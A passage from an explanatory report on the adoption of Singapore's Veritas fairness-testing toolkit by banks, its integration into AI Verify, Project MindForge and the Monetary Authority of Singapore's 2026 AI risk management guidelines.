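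UOB has given the clearest recent account of fairness testing. In The Asian Banker's *UOB strengthens responsible AI governance for enterprise deployment*, Alvin Eng, UOB's head of enterprise AI, said in 2025 that the bank tests and validates all its models before launch and builds in the FEAT principles from the start. UOB monitors demographic parity and equal opportunity, with automatic alerts, and staff must correct or justify a poor result. UOB's undated page *Data Ethics* adds that the bank has high-materiality models independently validated.

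This is good evidence that the principles affect UOB's daily work. It is only weak evidence that the bank uses the toolkit, because a data scientist can compute both metrics in a few lines of code and Eng didn't name the tool his bank uses. He mentioned early industry discussions about whether shared or open-source components could meet banks' common needs in AI risk and compliance. The Veritas Toolkit was meant to be such a component for fairness. Eng may have had newer kinds of AI in mind, but if every large bank already relied on the toolkit, the discussions would probably be further along.

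DBS piloted both the methodology and the software, but it doesn't mention Veritas in either of two 2025 articles about its use of AI. In *Responsible AI in banking* (2025), the bank reports more than 1,500 AI models in 370 uses and credits its governance to PURE, a framework for judging whether a use of data is purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable. DBS's *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance* (2025) dates PURE to 2019, before any of the Veritas documents, and describes a staff course on fairness in AI. Both articles were written for the public, and they don't show whether DBS absorbed the Veritas methodology into its own rules, as the pilots intended, or put it aside.

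Other firms' statements are more general. Swiss Re wrote that it was integrating the FEAT methodology into its group data governance. Accenture's *Creating groundbreaking guidelines for responsible AI* (2022) mentions advising financial institutions that were adopting the methodologies, but gives no names or numbers. Accenture helped write the methodologies and build the software, so it had an interest in describing them as a success.

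Vendors could spread the toolkit further than any single bank could. MAS announced in 2023 that it had worked with IBM and SAS, which sell AI software to banks, to integrate the toolkit with their products. A bank could then run the tests in software it already pays for. MAS didn't say in the announcement how many customers had the feature or switched it on.

The software's own records add little evidence of its use. Safety CLI's *Veritastool* lists the package's releases up to version 2.0.2, and several of the version 1.0 updates changed only documentation, specifications or a web link. These releases show that developers maintained the package. Even high download figures would reveal little about banks' use of it, because automated systems download a package each time they rebuild a program, and a bank that keeps an internal copy may hardly appear in the figures.

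### What outsiders can't check

The public can read the method and run the code, but can't see the results for a real bank's customers. According to the Gradient Institute, the banks in the first phase assessed similar systems of their own internally to make sure that the synthetic and open-data studies were realistic. The banks didn't publish these assessments, because publication was voluntary and would have exposed the confidential details that the synthetic studies were designed to protect.

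There is a good case for this arrangement. If MAS had demanded real results, banks' lawyers would probably have advised them to stay out, and the industry would have had no shared method. Whoever generates synthetic data can also decide whether each applicant would repay, including those the model refuses, and can add a bias on purpose to see whether the test finds it. Anyone with the same data can repeat the work.

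The findings describe synthetic data, which limits what they show about real customers. In Swiss Re's data set, men missed out on simplified underwriting, but a reader can't tell whether the gap reflects a pattern among real customers or comes from how the data were generated. Jamieson and Lai wrote in 2021 that it "remains to be seen" how the fairness principles would fare beyond simulated studies. Since then, the firms have published more about procedures than about results.

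Firms could narrow this gap by publishing how many models they tested in a year, how many fell outside their own fairness limits and how many they changed as a result. These figures would not reveal customer data or the details of any model. MAS's summary of the seven pilots contains no such figures.

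## The move into AI Verify and the 2026 guidelines

When MAS released version 1.0 in February 2022, it already planned to add the toolkit to the government's general framework for testing AI. It did so about three years later with a second edition, which runs as a plug-in for that framework, AI Verify. By then, MAS had turned much of its attention to generative AI and was working towards guidelines on AI risk for every financial institution in Singapore.

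### What AI Verify adds

AI Verify is an open-source testing framework and toolkit for AI in any sector. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, set up the AI Verify Foundation to look after it, according to Resaro, a testing firm that belongs to the foundation.

The framework has 11 ethics principles, each with a process checklist. AI Verify Foundation counts 85 testable criteria across the checklists. A company completes the checklists to describe how it builds and manages a system, and runs technical tests on the model for fairness, explainability and robustness. The software combines the checklist answers and test results in a report. The user can choose a standard template, which fixes the layout and the tests, or design a report from scratch.

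The company supplies the model, a data set and the completed checklists. The model can be a single file, a pipeline that includes the data preparation steps, or a connection to a model running elsewhere. Outside developers can add tests as plug-ins. Veritas is a "stock" plug-in, meaning it comes with AI Verify.

The combination gives a bank access to robustness tests, which check whether a model still works when its inputs are damaged or unusual. The original veritastool package has no such tests. AI Verify also has Veritas checklists, separate from its own, where a bank can keep its written answers. The bank can then record a gap in approval rates and its reasons for accepting that gap in the same document.

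The combination also leaves a bank with two sets of fairness tests, because AI Verify already had its own. The two could highlight different metrics for the same model. In the invented credit example, men and women had equal results on equal opportunity but not on the false omission rate. A bank that runs both sets should decide beforehand which result it will judge the model by, and write down why, so that it isn't tempted to pick whichever looks better.

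### The launch

The AI Verify Foundation, MAS and Resaro launched the integration at an event in Singapore for people who build or govern AI in finance. The launch probably took place between May 2024 and May 2025. The foundation's account of the event gives no date, but the account was online by May 2025, and Resaro was still contributing to AI Verify Toolkit 2.0, the release that includes Veritas, after May 2024.

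AI Verify Foundation calls the event the "official launch" and describes the toolkit as live, but it also tells readers to wait for the "upcoming public release" of the integration. Perhaps the audience saw a working version before the public could download it.

At the event, Resaro's lead product manager, Timothy Lin, demonstrated the new set-up. The organisers claim that a configuration process which used to take 15 minutes now needs two lines of code and less than two minutes. They don't describe the computer or the earlier procedure, so the figure is best read as a promise that set-up will be more convenient. Configuration is also the quickest part of the job, so the time saved matters little to a team that spends weeks agreeing on what fairness means for its loan model.

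### Running a Veritas test in AI Verify

The plug-in has its own Python package, aiverify-veritastool. PyPI describes a workflow that goes roughly as follows:

1. The data scientist installs the package and explores the model in a notebook, with the same functions as in the original toolkit.
2. Once the settings are final, the data scientist runs the test again from the command line.
3. The software saves the results in AI Verify's format.
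4. The user uploads them to the AI Verify portal, adds the checklists and generates a report.

A user can also skip the second step and convert the notebook's results directly. The same function converts model artifacts from the older toolkit, so a bank doesn't have to repeat past tests to bring the results into the portal. Conversion changes only the format, so an artifact from 2023 still describes the model and customers of that year.

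The command-line run probably avoids a possible problem in the notebook tutorial, where the stored predictions may have come from a different model than the one used for the explanations. The sample command takes a model file and no stored predictions, so the software presumably makes the predictions itself. The fairness results and the explanations would then come from the same model.

The command also puts the groups, the threshold and the metric in a few lines of text that a colleague can read and rerun. PyPI gives a version for Docker, a program that packages software with everything it needs to run. An assessor can use it to repeat the test on another machine without recreating the data scientist's set-up.

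The sample lets the software choose the fairness metric. It sets `fair_concern` but omits `fair_priority` and `fair_impact`, two other settings that appear to guide the choice, so the software must either use defaults for them or ignore them. A bank that has to defend its metric would do better to specify it directly.

### Who maintains the code?

PyPI lists three developers for the AI Verify edition: AI Verify, MAS Veritas and Resaro. Accenture and Bank of China, the main developers of the first two versions, are not on the list. The instructions for building and testing the package all start from AI Verify's code folder. This suggests that the AI Verify Foundation now maintains the code with Resaro's help, though no one is listed as responsible for future repairs.

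The AI Verify edition is newer than the original package but has a lower version number, because the developers restarted the numbering under a new package name. Its PyPI page describes version 2.0.0, while the original reached 2.0.2. Someone who searches for "veritastool" and takes the highest number will therefore get the older edition. Checking the package index for later releases also helps in choosing between them, since the foundation could fix a fault in only one edition.

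### Why the tests don't suit chatbots and agents

The AI Verify Foundation describes Veritas as a tool for "traditional machine learning". Resaro says AI Verify as a whole is similarly limited to testing common supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, on tables of data and on images.

The limit exists because most of the credit-scoring metrics need a prediction and a true outcome for each customer. A chatbot that explains loan terms produces free text, and there is no single correct reply to compare it with.

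Part of the toolkit might still be useful if a bank let a language model approve loans. The tutorial fits a model only for the transparency analysis, so the fairness metrics appear to need just the decisions and outcomes. A bank could enter the language model's decisions as if they came from a credit score and compare approval rates for men and women. That comparison would not show whether the model had told women less about cheaper loans.

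Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are even harder to test. Suppose an agent asks female applicants for extra documents and then approves men and women at the same rate. The approval rates would look fine, but women would wait longer for their money. A bank could catch this by testing waiting times, but only if it had recorded them.

Singapore has other tools for these systems. The AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot as an open beta in May 2024. It tests language models with benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A starter kit for testing agents followed in October 2026. MAS is also working with the industry on safeguards for agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*).

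Even at the Veritas launch, the second half was about generative AI. The foundation presented early findings from a pilot that paired 16 companies using generative AI with specialist testers. Resaro's case study with the company Tookitaki covered anti-money-laundering work, for which a bank in 2021 would more likely have used the kind of model that Veritas can test.

### MindForge, the other toolkit

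MAS's later work with the industry is called Project MindForge. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge*, a law firm's guide, describes the project as "driven by the Veritas Initiative" and dates its announcement to June 2023, the same month as version 2.0 of the Veritas software. The first phase covered generative AI in banks and produced a white paper on its risks and opportunities. The second phase added insurers and asset managers and expanded the scope to include traditional AI and agents.

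Five of the seven firms that had piloted the Veritas methodology (DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Standard Chartered and UOB) joined the second phase of MindForge, as did Accenture. The other two, BNY Mellon and Singlife, are not on Rajah & Tann's list of participants. The list includes 24 financial institutions, of which 12 are banks, eight are insurers and four are capital market firms.

On 20 March 2026 MAS published the results as an "AI Risk Management Toolkit", which is a set of documents rather than software. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies* (Yeo, 2026) lists a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies. A bank that says it follows "the MAS toolkit" could now mean either a Python package that measures fairness or a manual on running an AI risk programme.

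The manual covers far more topics. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* sets out the 17 "considerations" in the executive handbook, which run from the board's responsibilities through buying AI from vendors to staff training. The Veritas Toolkit would fit best under the two on building a system with relevant metrics and testing it before deployment.

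Linklaters mentions the Veritas methodology and toolkit as background to MindForge, but its list of considerations names no software and does not include the word "fairness". The closest items concern whether a system and its use of data are compatible with "ethical, regulatory, and organisational standards". Fairness was the whole subject of the first Veritas methodology, but in this list it is at most one standard among many. This does not show that the consortium forgot about fairness, because a one-line summary leaves out a lot and the operational handbook is nearly seven times as long.

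The published case studies, which cover DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm, show the same pattern. Yeo's example from DBS is CodeBuddy, which helps the bank's programmers write code. The bank's safeguards include human oversight, strict data controls and a phased launch. These are sensible for a coding assistant, and none requires comparing approval rates.

Rajah & Tann reports that the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on guardrails for generative AI four days after the MindForge release. MAS also said it would set up a workgroup to develop further resources and update the operational handbook to reflect its supervisory expectations, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Any future recommendation of particular testing software would therefore most likely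 appear in the operational handbook.

### Do the 2026 guidelines require the toolkit?

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks throughout a system's life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk.

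The guidelines are more authoritative than the FEAT principles, which MAS offered as voluntary guidance. They set out what MAS expects firms to have in place, though each firm still decides how to meet those expectations.

The 2026 guidelines take effect in two stages. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms should meet sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. The first stage covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers life cycle controls and capability (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

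The second date matters more for Veritas. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists fairness, testing and human oversight among the life cycle controls. If MAS kept fairness there in the final text, banks have until October 2028 to meet the fairness expectations, almost ten years after MAS published the FEAT principles.

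MAS wrote in its feedback form that the draft guidelines "complement" the FEAT principles. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, another law firm's note on the draft, advises that many firms will need to extend their existing frameworks, including FEAT, particularly for generative AI. A bank that built the Veritas questions into its governance after the 2023 pilots could keep them.

None of this requires firms to use the software. Tan, Xinhua and Digital Policy Alert don't mention the Veritas Toolkit in their accounts of the final guidelines, and it is unconfirmed whether MAS names it in the full text or in its response to the consultation. It would be surprising if MAS ordered every firm to run one Python package, since Tan reports that respondents strongly supported an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. Such an order would make even less sense for a small firm whose only AI is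 a chatbot, because the toolkit can't test chatbots.

Recommending the toolkit is more plausible, perhaps as one acceptable way to test a credit or underwriting model. For now, banks appear to be free to use either the toolkit or their own code to help meet the guidelines. UOB possibly uses its own code.

### What a supervisor could learn from a Veritas report

If a bank gave MAS a Veritas report on its credit-scoring model, the report would help with some parts of the guidelines much more than others.

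| Area of the guidelines | Date | What a Veritas report could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight by the board and senior management | October 2027 | Very little, beyond any checklist answers about who approved the model |
| Risk management systems | October 2027 | A fairness result to file with the model's entry in the bank's AI inventory |
| Life cycle controls | October 2028 | Comparisons between groups, explanations of predictions, and the settings behind them |
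| Capability and capacity | October 2028 | Indirect evidence that staff can run a fairness test |

Its best feature is that someone else can check it. A supervisor who doubted the bank's choice of metric could ask to see the rest of the table, including any worse ratios that the software didn't highlight, and could ask the bank to rerun the command with another threshold or other groups. This partly solves the problem of firms setting themselves an easy test, because the bank can still choose the easy test but can't easily hide the harder ones from a regulator who knows to ask.

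The report would cover only the models the bank had tested. Ten clean reports from a bank with as many models as DBS would be of little use to the supervisor without a list of the other models and the reasons for not testing them. An AI inventory is meant to supply that information. The MindForge handbook covers inventories, but the Veritas Toolkit does not provide one.

A single report can also go out of date if the bank retrains its model or starts lending to a different sort of customer. MindForge's considerations include continued monitoring and a record of changes to each system. The bank could run the Veritas command after every retraining and keep the results, so the supervisor would have a series of them to look at. But the bank has to arrange for this itself and make sure someone reads the results.

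MAS also could not use the reports to rank banks, because each bank chooses its own metric and threshold. MAS could ask all banks to report a few common metrics in addition to their own. This would make comparison easier, but banks might then tune their models to those metrics.

A bank may be unable to run every Veritas test on a model it buys. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms answer for the AI in the services they deliver, including AI that others develop or operate. If the vendor scores a set of test customers, the bank can use those scores to measure gaps between groups. To explain the gaps, it generally needs the model and, for some tests, the training data. The vendor may regard both as trade secrets. A bank that wants a full Veritas report on a bought model should negotiate access before it signs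 the contract.
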